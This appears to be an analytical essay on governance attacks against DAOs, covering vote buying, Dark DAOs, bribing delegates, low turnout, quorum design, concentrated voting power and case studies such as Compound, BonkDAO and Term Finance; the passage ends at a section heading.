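LobbyFi and Hidden Hand operate in public, but a "Dark DAO" would buy votes in secret. *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (Daian and colleagues, 2018), a post on the blog Hacking Distributed, introduced the idea. It begins with the obstacles to buying votes in political elections, where vote buying is usually a crime, sellers cannot be sure of payment, and a secret ballot lets voters take the money and then vote as they like. Most DAO votes are public, so a buyer can check them, and a program can make the payment automatically. Buyers and sellers who use accounts without names are also harder to prosecute.

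A program that buys votes openly leaves a record that other members can see and respond to. A Dark DAO would avoid this by handling the deals inside secure chips, which keep their data hidden and can prove remotely which program they are running. The buyer could be sure of getting the votes, and the sellers of getting paid and keeping their tokens. Outsiders would not know how many people had joined or how much money was involved, and even the organiser might not. A failed attempt could go unnoticed.

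Even suspicion of such a scheme could do harm. The post describes how someone who expected to lose a vote could secretly buy votes for the other side to discredit its victory. Checking that each account belongs to a different person would not prevent any of this, since real people can sell their votes.

In 2018 Daian and his co-authors saw practical obstacles, such as the need for a licence from the chip maker Intel and possible flaws in the chips. *DAO Decentralization* (2023), by Austgen and colleagues, presented working prototypes. According to Colebrander and Nave, the prototypes ran on Oasis Sapphire, an existing blockchain that uses secure chips to keep programs' data private. The prototypes showed that the technology was ready, but no prototype can establish whether enough holders would join to win a contested vote.

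Nobody has publicly identified a Dark DAO in real use. Feichtinger and colleagues knew of none in 2024, and Colebrander and Nave found no sign of one in Arbitrum the following year, when they compared the voting records of more than 42,000 accounts across 69 proposals. Among accounts that had voted more than ten times, no two had identical records. That makes a permanent hidden block of votes less likely, but a group that sold its votes on one proposal and otherwise voted independently would not have shown up. Secret ballots could make hidden purchases harder by preventing buyers from checking how people voted.

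### Bribing a delegate

An attacker can bribe a few delegates instead of thousands of token holders if those delegates control the holders' votes. Feichtinger's group suggests that delegates may also be much cheaper to bribe than people who own the same number of tokens, because most of the loss from a bad decision falls on the holders who delegated to them.

Suppose 1,000 of the holders in the 10,000-holder DAO have chosen the same delegate, who owns only $1,000 of tokens. The delegate has as many votes as the large holder described earlier and the same 1 in 10 chance of deciding the result. The large holder would want $100,000 for those votes, but the delegate would expect to lose only a tenth of $1,000, or $100. If the delegate cared only about the value of those tokens, a bribe would cost even less than buying the votes one by one from the holders.

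Delegates do have other things to lose. Most of them are publicly known, at least under a pseudonym. One who took a bribe could lose their reputation and the income that depends on it, and Feichtinger and colleagues add that criminal charges are possible. If q is the chance that the bribe comes to light and R is what the delegate would then lose, the delegate gains by accepting only when

B > pL + qR.

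Suppose the delegate has a 50% chance of being exposed, which would cost them $200,000. Their price then rises from $100 to $100,100, about what the large holder would want. Unlike the loss on the tokens, the risk of exposure deters the delegate even if their vote is unlikely to be decisive.

R varies a great deal. A known company with other clients has more to lose than someone who can start again under a new pseudonym. A DAO's own penalties are usually mild. *The ArbitrumDAO Code of Conduct* asks contributors to vote for what they believe to be in Arbitrum's best interests. The DAO can remove delegates from its incentive programme or from elected posts if they repeatedly hide a conflict of interest before voting for themselves, or do so once in a serious case. A removed delegate loses little more than their future pay from the DAO, which may be far less than an attacker could offer from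 a large treasury.

Colebrander and Nave found no confirmed case of private bribery among Arbitrum's delegates, and noted that many of the largest are publicly known or linked to registered companies. But private bribes are hard to detect, and a Dark DAO would make them even harder to detect. If secrecy reduced the chance of exposure in the example from 50% to 1%, the delegate's price would fall from $100,100 to $2,100.

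## Low turnout and the cost of a majority

An attacker can pay token holders for their votes, but may not need to if most of them never vote. A DAO counts only the votes cast, and a majority of those can be a very small share of all tokens.

### How few tokens vote

Feichtinger and colleagues measured turnout in 26 DAOs at the end of March 2024, using each one's last five completed votes. Turnout averaged 5% of all tokens, or about 3.6% without Curve, where 47% of tokens voted. In half of the DAOs, turnout was below 3%.

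Twenty of the DAOs require holders to delegate before they can vote. In these DAOs, delegates voted with an average of 34% of the delegated tokens, ranging from about 1% to 81%. Overall turnout can be close to zero even when delegates are active. In one DAO, delegates voted with 76% of the delegated tokens, but the tokens they voted with made up only 0.1% of the supply because hardly anyone had delegated.

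Turnout measured in tokens can also look high when almost nobody votes. In Abracadabra's October 2026 vote, turnout was nearly 40% of the token supply, about eight times the survey's average, but Harrison reports that only two accounts voted. At BonkDAO, which lost its treasury in July 2026, seven accounts voted while more than 18,000 eligible members did not, according to the news site Unlock Blockchain. Both DAOs were in trouble, so these figures are weak evidence of whether turnout in general has changed since 2024.

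### Why holders stay away

Voting on a blockchain usually costs a fee, and reading a proposal takes time. Let c be the cost of both. If p is again the chance of deciding the result and L the possible loss, voting pays only when

p × L > c.

In the earlier example of a DAO with 10,000 small holders, p × L was about $1. A $2 fee would exceed that, even without counting the time it takes to read the proposal. Small stakes make votes cheap to buy and also give holders little reason to vote.

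Fees don't fully explain low turnout. Abracadabra held its vote on the website Snapshot, where voting is free, and still only two accounts took part. The incentive argument is also incomplete, because p, the chance of casting the deciding vote, rises as turnout falls. A holder who knew that nobody else would vote would have a good reason to vote. Nearly empty votes therefore suggest that many holders don't know a vote is happening.

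Feichtinger's group found that DAOs reach their members mainly through X, Telegram and Discord, and knew of no DAO in the sample with a more reliable channel. Some token holders may have stopped reading those messages. Members who follow a vote can usually see the running totals, and may not bother to vote if their side seems well ahead. An attacker can then vote at the last moment, leaving those members no time to respond.

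Abandoned projects are the extreme case of low turnout. People lose interest in a failed project, but its programs keep running and may still control money. Synthetify's DAO had been inactive for ten months when an attacker took its funds in October 2023. The survey found that smaller DAOs tended to be more at risk.

### What an attacker has to outnumber

Suppose a DAO's quorum is Q votes in favour, and o votes go against the attacker's proposal. The attacker needs at least Q votes and more than o, so at an average price of P per token the outlay is about

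A ≈ P × max(Q, o).

Holders who stay away add nothing to o, however many tokens they have.

An attacker can't know o in advance, but where only delegated tokens count, an attacker with more votes than all the other delegates combined is certain to win. If holders can vote without delegating, the attacker needs a majority of all tokens to be certain. With fewer, the attacker could lose if a warning brings out enough opponents.

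Feichtinger and colleagues compared these targets with the number of tokens available on Uniswap. Only two DAOs had more tokens for sale there than holders usually voted with, and none had more than holders had delegated. The count left out company-run exchanges such as Binance, whose stocks are hard to measure, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. BonkDAO's attacker later bought votes on company-run exchanges.

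### Build Finance and Indexed Finance

On 9 February 2022, someone proposed giving themselves the power to create new BUILD, the governance token of Build Finance, a DAO set up to fund new ventures. Members spotted the proposal, called for votes against it on Discord, and defeated it. The next day the attacker moved their tokens to another account and made a second proposal, which passed unnoticed. The attacker then created new BUILD, exchanged it for the other currencies in BUILD's trading pools, and came away with about $470,000. Feichtinger's survey says that some of the attacker's votes came from tokens bought on exchanges, but gives no price for them.

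Indexed Finance managed investment portfolios until a theft in October 2021, after which interest in the project faded. Its DAO still controlled a collection of tokens. On 16 November 2023, someone bought the governance token NDX, proposed to take control of the DAO's assets, voted for the proposal and sold the NDX, all within about ten hours. One of the founders called for votes against the proposal, and the opponents narrowly won. Selling the NDX had left the attacker below the voting weight needed to make a proposal, so anyone could have cancelled it before the vote ended, but nobody did.

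Fearing another attempt, members proposed to transfer the assets to a program that nobody controlled, so that no one could ever retrieve them. On 22 November a different account, with more NDX than the first attacker, made a similar takeover proposal. The defenders didn't have enough votes to defeat it. But voting on their own proposal had opened before this attacker bought NDX, so the new tokens didn't count in that vote. The defenders could still pass their proposal, and it would take effect before the attacker's.

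Neither side wanted that outcome. They negotiated through messages attached to blockchain transactions, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. The DAO then gave control of the assets to a group of former contributors.

Both DAOs defeated a first attempt by rallying absent voters, but neither could outvote a second attempt within a week. Because an attacker can try again as often as they can afford to, holders have to turn out every time to stop them.

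### The attacks of 2026

BonkDAO manages a treasury of BONK, a memecoin on the Solana blockchain. On 30 June 2026 someone submitted a proposal that looked like a plan to reform the DAO. Its list of actions included a transfer of 4.4 trillion BONK from the treasury to an account that the proposer controlled.

*BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026), a report by the security firm QuillAudits, puts the cost of the votes at about $4.4 million. On 4 and 5 July a separate account bought and borrowed about 882 billion BONK, just over the quorum, which was 1% of the supply. Another security firm, Halborn, calculates that the attacker cast 99.878% of the votes. Opponents voted with 711 million BONK, less than a thousandth of 1% of the supply. BonkDAO had set no delay between a vote and its execution, so the treasury emptied as soon as voting closed on 6 July.

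QuillAudits also gives a turnout of 2.9%. All votes combined came to just over 1% of the supply, so the firm must have measured turnout against a smaller total.

BonkDAO estimated the loss at $20 million and said it had identified the exchange accounts used to buy the votes. *Скупили голоса — украли $20 миллионов* (Antipov, 2026) points out that BonkDAO never published how much the attacker spent. The net cost was probably below $4.4 million, because the attacker could resell the tokens. Rekt's anonymous report, *BonkDAO*, states that the voting account sold $5.3 million of BONK, starting about an hour after the theft. That figure looks too high, because all 882 billion tokens were worth about $4 million at the price implied by BonkDAO's loss estimate, and the attacker had to return any that were borrowed.

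The case also casts doubt on the idea that a treasury held in the DAO's own token is a poor target. BonkDAO's stolen treasury was entirely in BONK, yet Antipov reports that the price had fallen only about 7% by that evening. Perhaps buyers of BONK never cared much about the DAO. However, the attacker has not tried to sell the whole sum. About $188,000 went to an exchange. The rest is in an account that needs approval from several keys, according to the analytics firm Chainalysis, cited in The Defiant's *BonkDAO Attacker Moves $19M Loot Into New 'BONK 2.0' DAO*.

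Control of Term Finance was far cheaper. Term ran vaults, which pool customers' deposits and lend them out, and each vault had its own small DAO. Customers got no votes until they exchanged their vault shares for a separate voting token, and almost nobody did. In August, an attacker spent 0.5 ether on shares in the ether vault, exchanged them, and held 90.7% of the votes, according to *~$10.26M Lost* (2026), a report by the security firm BlockSec.

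The vault did have a minimum turnout, which Rekt's *Term Labs* gives as 5% of the voting tokens in existence. Only 0.535 tokens existed, so at that week's ether price the attacker needed about $65 of votes to meet the minimum. The attacker gained control of six vaults this way and removed about $8.5 million.

Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M* (2026), a summary of a news story, puts the cost of the votes at $951. BlockSec's description of the attack gives a figure of 0.5 ether, which was worth about $1,200, and doesn't give a separate price for the votes in the other five vaults. On either figure, each dollar spent on votes gave access to several thousand dollars of deposits.

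One Term depositor with slightly more than half an ether of voting tokens at the snapshot could have outvoted the attacker in the ether vault, where about $6.9 million was at risk, so small stakes can't explain the depositors' absence. The attacker could have bought more tokens in response, but at a higher price and against at least one opponent who was paying attention. Depositors could also veto changes during a seven-day delay, but this was of little use when so few of them had taken up their votes.

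The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026) reports that Term Labs, the company behind the service, confirmed the attack but not the amount lost. The $8.5 million estimate comes from two security firms and is about 68% of all the money in the vaults. Term Labs then closed the vaults to new deposits and removed the powers of the vaults' DAOs, but left withdrawals open. According to Rekt, by late August the company had not published a plan to repay customers.

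YAM Finance, a project with a small treasury, survived a takeover attempt in July 2022 when its team used special powers to cancel a proposal that would have handed over $3.1 million. Whale Alert's *YAM Finance faces governance takeover attempt* (2026), another news summary, reports a later attempt in which an attacker delegated about 504,000 YAM to their own account. That was enough to meet the quorum and propose taking control of the DAO's contracts and treasury, with about $337,000 at risk. The summary is dated 2 September 2026, before the vote ended, and the outcome is not established.

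Hifi Finance, a lending service, showed warning signs more than two years before it was attacked. In the survey's data from March 2024, only 2% of Hifi's tokens were used to vote, and three accounts each held more tokens than all holders had delegated in total. Any one of the three could have gained a majority by delegating its tokens to itself. Nobody could cancel a malicious proposal.

The attack came in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* relies on the account of a blockchain researcher known as Spreek. In Spreek's account, the attacker won a last-minute vote with the help of four transfers funded through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from. The attacker then created 25 million governance tokens, and about $1 million of users' collateral left Hifi Finance. The account does not include the cost of the votes or link the attack to the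 three large holders.

The survey had recorded Hifi's treasury as worth almost nothing compared with its delegated tokens, so comparing only the treasury with the price of a majority would not have revealed a risk. But V, the value that a vote can reach, also includes customers' money if the DAO controls the programs that hold it.

| DAO and date | Cost of the votes | Votes obtained | Sum at risk | Outcome | Source |
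|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build Finance, February 2022 | No figure | Enough to pass a second proposal | About $470,000 | Attacker took it | Feichtinger and colleagues |
| Indexed Finance, 16 November 2023 | No figure | Slightly fewer than the opponents had | The DAO's remaining tokens | Members voted it down | Feichtinger and colleagues |
| Indexed Finance, 22 November 2023 | No figure | More than the opponents had | The DAO's remaining tokens | Attacker withdrew for about $10,000 | Feichtinger and colleagues |
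| BonkDAO, July 2026 | About $4.4 million, before resale | 882 billion, over 99% of votes cast | About $20 million | Attacker took it and still held most of it days later | QuillAudits, Halborn |
| Term, August 2026 | $951 by one report; about 0.5 ether for one vault | 90.7% in one vault | About $8.5 million | Attacker took it | BlockSec, Whale Alert |
| YAM, September 2026 | No figure | About 504,000, enough for the quorum | About $337,000 | Not established | Whale Alert |
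| Hifi, October 2026 | No figure | A majority, in a last-minute vote | About $1 million | Collateral left the service | EconoTimes |

Other attacks that year followed the same pattern. In March, after an attacker spent about $1,800 on tokens, a proposal threatened $1.08 million at Moonwell, a lending service (The Block). In June, trading pools for a token called TOP lost $1.58 million in a takeover (The Defiant, *BonkDAO Treasury Drained of $20M via Malicious Proposal*). Someone spent $20,200 to gain control of applications holding $9.5 million on Neutron, a blockchain already in maintenance mode (White, *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*). In August, Binance flagged a suspicious proposal aimed at a treasury of about $1.2 million (Faridi, 2026, *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*).

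There were many attacks in one year, but the published reports on BonkDAO, Term, YAM and Hifi contain no evidence that anyone used software to search for weak DAOs. QuillAudits, Halborn and BlockSec explain how the votes succeeded, but not how the attackers chose their targets. Balances and voting rules are public, so a person could have found these DAOs by hand. The reports also don't show that one group was responsible. The attackers of Term and Hifi both used Tornado Cash, but anyone can use the service, so this is weak evidence of a connection.

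Falling token prices may be part of the explanation. When a governance token loses value, votes become cheaper, while customers' deposits in ether or digital dollars may keep their value. This would make old DAOs better targets even if attackers had not become better at finding them. After the attack, BONK was about 93% below its peak, according to Rekt.

### The quorum dilemma

A higher quorum looks like the obvious remedy, since it forces an attacker to buy more votes when nobody opposes the proposal. But honest members have to meet the same quorum. Let h be the number of votes that an ordinary, uncontroversial proposal receives. The quorum deters an attacker who ignores resale only if P × Q > V, and the DAO can go on making decisions only if Q ≤ h. Both conditions can hold only when

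P × h > V.

The tokens that usually vote must therefore be worth more than everything a vote can control. Otherwise, an attacker can profitably buy enough tokens to meet any quorum that members can meet. The tokens must be worth even more if the attacker can resell them, because recovering part of the price lets the attacker afford more votes.

At BonkDAO, 1% of the supply cost about $4.4 million. At that price, the quorum would have had to exceed 4.5% of the supply, or about 4 trillion votes, for buying that many votes to cost more than the $20 million treasury held. Members other than the attacker cast about 1 billion votes, one four-thousandth of that number. Turnout may have been higher on proposals that members had heard about, but it would have had to be vastly higher for the DAO to pass anything with such a quorum.

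A DAO can also try to raise h. One idea is to have AI agents vote for absent holders. An easier step is to remove obstacles for human voters, such as Term's separate voting token, which kept depositors with millions of dollars at stake from voting.

BlockSec recommends that a DAO that controls customers' money set its minimum turnout as a fixed number of tokens. Term's minimum was a percentage of the active voting tokens, so it shrank to almost nothing as the number of active tokens fell. A fixed number avoids this, but it can become impossible to meet if the supply of tokens falls.

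Abracadabra had this second problem, because its quorum was 3 billion SPELL and only a little over 1 billion existed by the time of the October vote. Even a unanimous vote would have failed. Nobody could change the quorum on the DAO's Snapshot page, because former team members held the keys and could not be reached. The organisers instead wrote a new quorum of 30%, or about 300 million SPELL, into the proposal to close the project. They counted the proposal as passed under that new quorum, although Snapshot still displays it as rejected.

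The old quorum plainly had to be lowered, but lowering it did not produce the majority. The first attempt, in September, attracted just over 100 million votes, too few to meet even the new quorum. In October, Harrison reports, an account labelled as Abracadabra's treasury cast 296 million votes. The only other voter was the proposal's author, who cast 100 million, nearly all of them bought with money that came mostly from the same treasury account. Holders of about 600 million SPELL, enough to defeat the proposal, did not vote.

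The organisers described the 30% quorum as in line with market standards. It is far higher than the 4% that OpenZeppelin calls usual, but the 300 million SPELL needed to meet it were worth only $26,000. At that price the entire supply was worth less than $90,000, while the treasury account had recently accumulated about $3 million in ether. Even a 100% quorum would have required tokens worth far less than the treasury, and it would have let a single absent holder block every decision.

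## Large holders and delegates

Two accounts decided Abracadabra's closure. In bigger DAOs, a handful of the hundreds or thousands of delegates usually hold most of the votes. Some of these large voters are raiders, while others are founders, investors or popular delegates who have broken no rule but may not want what the other members want.

### Counting accounts

A common measure of concentration is the Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of accounts that together hold more than half the votes. Srinivasan and Lee proposed it in 2017 for blockchains in general, according to *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025). If five holders have 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 tokens, the coefficient is 2, because the largest holder has only 30 of the 100 tokens but the two largest together have 55.

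The coefficient doesn't reflect how votes are spread within or outside that smallest majority. A DAO whose largest holder has 49 tokens, and whose other four have about 13 each, also scores 2, although its largest holder is much closer to deciding alone. Low turnout can also reduce the number of holders needed for a majority. If the holders with 25 and 20 tokens don't vote, only 55 votes remain, and the largest holder's 30 are a majority.

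Splitting tokens between accounts makes the coefficient misleading. If the largest holder splits their 30 tokens across three accounts, the three biggest accounts hold 25, 20 and 15 tokens, and all three are needed to pass 50. The coefficient rises from 2 to 3, even though the same five people have the same votes.

### Counting blocs

Voting-bloc entropy avoids this problem by grouping voters who want the same things. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *DAO Decentralization*, the paper that also presented the Dark DAO prototypes. In the version they use most, two voters belong to the same bloc if they prefer the same outcome in every vote under study. If *b* is the largest bloc's share of all tokens, then

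entropy = −log₂(b).

A score of 0 means one bloc holds all the tokens, and each increase of 1 means the largest bloc's share is half as large. If the five holders in the example are treated as separate voters, the score is −log₂(0.30), or 1.74. If those with 25, 20 and 10 tokens always want the same result, they form a bloc of 55, and the score drops to 0.86. Opening more accounts doesn't change the score, because one person's accounts all belong to the same bloc.

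Holders who don't care about the outcome form a bloc that Austgen and colleagues call the "inactivity whale". In one of their examples, half the tokens don't vote, and the active voters other than whales favour a proposal by two to one. Whales with only 12.6% of all tokens can then defeat it. Herding also enlarges blocs, since people whose votes are public may follow influential members to protect their reputations.

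Nobody can observe what voters want, so anyone using the measure has to estimate it from voting records. An estimate based on routine proposals could put everyone in one bloc merely because they all agreed on sensible changes. Newly opened accounts have no voting record. The measure is therefore more useful for thinking about how a rule might change a DAO than for spotting a raider in advance. A successor paper, *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), keeps the idea that voters with closely aligned interests have a centralising effect.

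### How concentrated DAOs are

At the end of March 2024, Feichtinger and colleagues found three DAOs in which a single delegate held a majority of the delegated votes (a Nakamoto coefficient of 1). In six DAOs, including Hifi, at least one account held more tokens than all holders together had delegated, so it could have gained a majority by delegating to itself.

Newer data also show concentrated voting power. *Systematizing DAO Governance* reports delegate figures for 52 DAOs, using records from 5 October 2026. In the median DAO, the largest delegate held 41.6% of the delegated votes and the ten largest held 97.8%. The median Nakamoto coefficient was 2. These are different DAOs from the 2024 sample, so the figures don't show whether concentration has increased.

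The same data make quorums look even weaker as a defence. In 24 of the 49 DAOs for which the comparison was possible, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone, although they might still lose the vote. In another 11, the quorum was higher than all delegated votes combined, so nothing could pass until more holders delegated. Inactive DAOs explain only part of this, because one delegate could meet the quorum in 14 of 23 recently active DAOs.

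A low coefficient doesn't always signal danger. In *Fairness in Token Delegation*, Messias and Ide (2025) calculated coefficients from data up to June 2025. Uniswap's was 16 and Compound's 13, much as in the 2024 survey. The coefficient of ENS, a service that sells readable names for blockchain accounts, had fallen from 17 to 1, probably because ENS had delegated 4 million tokens to a program. This program can only vote against proposals, so it can block a raid but can't pass anything.

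Far fewer people may decide a vote than even these coefficients suggest. In a talk on DAO voting, Messias reported that an average of only 2.84 voters were enough to supply half the votes on a proposal.

### How delegation concentrates votes

Delegation was meant to let absent holders' tokens count in votes. Austgen and colleagues prove that it also spreads power, provided that no delegate controls more tokens than the inactive bloc held. If the holders of 70% of tokens never vote, entropy is 0.51. If they split their tokens equally among seven delegates with different interests, each delegate controls 10% of all tokens and entropy rises to 3.32, as long as no other bloc is larger.

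If the holders of the idle 70% of tokens all choose the same delegate, the DAO becomes much easier to capture, because that delegate can pass any proposal with votes that previously went unused. Entropy stays at 0.51, since the measure treats 70% of the tokens the same whether they are idle or controlled by one delegate.

Messias and Ide think that voting websites push DAOs towards the second situation. Tally's site normally lists delegates by voting power, so newcomers see the largest first, which can help those delegates grow larger still. This is plausible, but Messias and Ide did not test whether a different order would change people's choices. Reputation also attracts votes. At Compound, the investment firms a16z and Polychain were among the delegates chosen by the most accounts. Messias and Ide also cite research on Uniswap which found that delegates with few tokens of their own, and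 delegates with ties to big venture firms, attracted unusually many votes.

Most accounts that delegate their votes delegate to themselves. At Uniswap, these made up 45,664 of 49,635 delegations, or 92%. But most of those accounts are small, so a few delegates can still decide the result even when thousands of people keep their own votes.

Messias and Ide suggest helping holders find delegates who share their priorities, as voting-advice websites do before German elections. They used language models to sort 391 forum users into five groups by interest, such as treasury management or technical innovation. Nobody has yet shown that this matching would spread votes more evenly.

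Limits on each delegate's votes are also vulnerable to Sybil identities, because a popular delegate can open a second account. Arbitrum's incentive programme pays delegates for reading proposals and voting. This can keep existing delegates active, but it gives holders no reason to choose different ones. If pay rises with voting weight, it also rewards delegates for collecting more votes.

### The Compound vote of July 2024

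On 6 May 2024 a large holder known as Humpy asked Compound for 92,000 COMP from its treasury. Humpy's proposal, *Treasury to Invest 5% of COMP holdings into goldCOMP Vault* (2024), was to invest the tokens for a year in a vault run by Humpy's group, the Golden Boys. The vault's stated yield was about 10% a year.

Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin, which advised Compound on security, warned members the next day. Haig reports in *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack* that five wallets with COMP from the exchange Bybit had delegated more than 228,000 votes to the proposal's author a few days earlier. In all, the group appeared to control 325,333 votes, about 81% of the quorum. Delegates rejected the proposal by about 710,000 votes to 96,000, according to Decentralised.co's *Humpty Dumpty Took Over a DAO*, and Humpy cancelled it.

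In July the group tried again with a "Trust Setup", a program that would let it invest or withdraw the money only after Compound's members had approved that step. Wintermute, a trading firm, objected that only the Golden Boys could carry out a withdrawal, so members could vote to recall the money and still not get it back. The group would also control the votes of the COMP in the vault. This proposal also failed (Tally, *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP*, 2024).

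A third proposal, on 24 July, used the same arrangement but asked for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million. Tally's copy of the text still describes this as 5% of the treasury's idle COMP, which is how the first proposal had described 92,000 COMP. If 92,000 COMP was 5%, then 499,000 was about 27%.

| Proposal made | COMP requested | Votes for | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | 92,000 | About 96,000 | About 710,000 | Rejected, then cancelled |
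| 15 July | 92,000 | 118,530 | 578,660 | Rejected |
| 24 July | 499,000 | 682,191 | 633,636 | Passed, then cancelled |

The third vote ended on a Sunday. Lewellen had warned that the timing seemed designed to catch members when they were less active. Until 34 minutes before the end, the proposal had about 118,600 votes in favour, almost the same as its predecessor's final total and less than a third of the quorum. Then another 563,591 votes in favour were cast, the last of them eight minutes before the deadline. These late votes made up more than 82% of all the votes in favour. The proposal passed by 48,555 votes.

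Pahari and colleagues linked 29 addresses to the attack. Over four months, these addresses had received about 564,000 COMP through four exchanges and borrowed another 118,000 from Compound's own lending service. Members had known of only about 325,000 COMP.

Opposition fell after the first vote but rose by about 55,000 votes in the third, although Pahari's team writes that it fell with each proposal. The team suggests that members expected the third proposal to fail like the others. Such complacency may still have mattered, because the 710,000 votes cast against the first proposal would have been enough to defeat the third.

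In *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues suggest that the group may have used the second vote to see how many votes its opponents could gather. The first two proposals each received far fewer votes than the 325,333 that Lewellen had traced, which suggests that the group was holding votes back. But it might have done so because it could see that it was losing.

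Dotcom's *Common Vulnerabilities* reports that only 57 of the roughly 290,000 addresses that held COMP voted on the third proposal. About 35 voted in favour and 22 against, according to blocmates' *The A-Z of Compound Finance's Latest 'Governance Attack' Allegations* (2024). The proposal had the broader support by that count, but it may have had only a few independent supporters if most of the 29 linked addresses voted separately.

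alextnetto.eth and colleagues estimated that the treasury's COMP would have raised the group's share of all COMP votes from 6% to 11%, or about 1.1 million votes. No proposal had attracted that much support since December 2022. An hour after the vote, a member proposed moving control of execution to Compound's community. The snapshot for that proposal was due shortly before the timelock on the $24 million transfer ended, so the group could not have used the new tokens to vote against it.

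The two sides settled before either proposal took effect. According to The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* (2024), the group gave up the transfer in return for a plan to pay 30% of Compound's new reserves each year to holders who locked up their COMP. The plan still needed a vote. Compound later appointed a guardian who could cancel such proposals.

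Humpy denied trying to steal and said that the Trust Setup prevented the group from diverting the money. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) also quotes Ogle, who helped control the group's account but had not known about the vote. Ogle considered the group self-serving but doubted that it meant harm. Even so, the vote fits the definition of capture fairly well. Delegates had twice rejected the idea by large majorities, and the final result depended on votes that most of them did not know came from a common source. The settlement was fairer because it offered every holder who locked up COMP a proportional share, but it also gave the group a concession for winning.

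### Late voting

Late voting, also called vote sniping, means holding back a decisive block of votes until opponents have little time to respond. It works best when the deadline is fixed and everyone can see the running total.

A snapshot doesn't prevent this. Compound's snapshot fixed everyone's voting weight before the vote began, so the attackers' votes were on the public ledger all weekend. Opponents could in principle have counted the votes not yet cast. But the 2024 survey found that Compound's delegates normally used only 22% of the votes they held. Most unused votes belonged to people who rarely voted, and nobody could tell which of the remaining ones belonged to attackers.

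Voting early can also be a tactic. Feichtinger and colleagues cite research in which a large early lead draws uninformed voters to the winning side. Some DAOs discourage late voting by extending the voting period when a proposal reaches its quorum near the end.

### Insiders who control the vote

Founders and their staff can control decisions by limiting which proposals token holders can make or see. In 13 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined, only selected accounts could make a proposal. Even if most token holders there wanted a change, they could not put it to a vote themselves. Anyone could make a proposal at MakerDAO, but its voting website showed only those put forward by facilitators from the core team.

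These restrictions protect a DAO. The attackers of Compound and BonkDAO both had to make a proposal before they could win a vote, and a careful gatekeeper could have blocked their proposals. But members must then rely on the gatekeeper to let through proposals the gatekeeper dislikes.

In early 2024 the core team of Sushi, a cryptocurrency exchange, wanted a more centralised structure. Some members resisted, and each side accused the other of trying to take control. Jared Grey, who led the project, accused Humpy of working with the dissidents to increase the supply of new Sushi tokens for Humpy's own gain. Both sides' accusations could have been justified, since members might lose power to the staff, a large holder, or one after the other.

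In a more recent example, Abracadabra's vote of October 2026, whoever controlled the treasury account could use the DAO's own tokens to decide its future. In the organisers' defence, the project was failing, someone had to close it, and other holders had enough votes to stop them. But those holders might have expected whoever controlled the treasury to carry out their decision rather than make it for them.

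### The case for large holders

Large holders have more reason than others to follow governance, because they have more to lose and a better chance of deciding the result. At Compound, the 22 addresses that opposed the third proposal averaged nearly 29,000 votes each, and they came close to defeating it. Thousands of small holders would have had to vote to match them.

Owning many tokens gives someone a reason to monitor governance, but many of the largest holders did not take part. According to alextnetto.eth and colleagues, exchanges, investors and other institutions with large amounts of COMP were not delegating it, because of legal rules, concerns about safe storage or lack of interest. The early warning came from a paid security adviser.

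Nor do losses always deter a large holder. Suppose a proposal costs all token holders a total of D, and someone who owns a share s of the tokens receives a private payment of G. That person still profits if

G > s × D.

Someone with 10% of the tokens would gain from paying themselves $1 million even if it cost holders $5 million in total, because their own share of the loss would be only $500,000. For example, in Humpy's earlier dispute with Balancer, another exchange, Humpy collected $1.8 million of newly created Balancer tokens in six weeks of 2022 from a pool that brought the exchange only $18,000 in fees, according to Haig. Even someone who owned half the existing tokens would have borne only about half the cost of creating the new ones, while keeping all the rewards.

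The Compound group also had a lot at stake, since the COMP it had obtained through exchanges was worth about $27 million. The price fell by nearly 7% in the day after the vote, giving the group a paper loss of about $2 million, far less than the $24 million it stood to control. The tokens it had borrowed did not expose it to this loss.

Market prices don't show whether large holders govern well overall. *Systematizing DAO Governance* found almost no link between concentrated voting power and the total value of a DAO's tokens across 28 DAOs (a rank correlation of −0.12). With so few DAOs, however, the test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or stronger, so it could have missed a moderate benefit or harm from large holders. DAOs with more delegates tended to be worth more, but this may be because successful projects attract more people.

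## Proposals that voters misread or never read

Compound's delegates had read and rejected the Golden Boys' plan twice before the group outvoted them in July 2024. Other attackers have won because voters misunderstood a proposal or never read it.

Most members can't read the code that a proposal will run, so they rely on the description, and the voting program doesn't check that the description matches the code. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, call it a mismatch when the code does something that a voter would not expect from the description. At Pepe Cash, for example, an attacker closely copied the wording of a proposal that members had already approved. The text described a transfer of about 4 trillion tokens to a named marketing wallet, but the code sent 12.6 trillion to an account that the attacker controlled.

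Checking the code seldom pays for a single voter. If m is the chance that a proposal is malicious and r is the cost of checking it, checking is worthwhile only when

m × p × L > r,

where p is again the chance of deciding the result and L the possible loss. Cai's team found 69 malicious proposals among 10,190 on Ethereum, which puts m at about 0.7%. In the earlier DAO of 10,000 small holders, where p × L was about $1, checking a proposal would be worth less than a cent. The formula leaves out the value of warning others. One careful reader can protect everyone if the others listen, which is a good argument for paying someone to read.

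Voters also tend to side with the proposer. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, studied 127,281 proposals on the website Snapshot. The option that a proposal's author voted for received a share of the voting weight 58.8 percentage points higher than that of an otherwise similar option. Where they could separate the author's own votes, removing them cut the gap from 45.6 points to 29.7. The remaining gap may come from voters following the author, but proposal authors may also sound out members first and propose only what is already popular.

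### How often the text and the code differ

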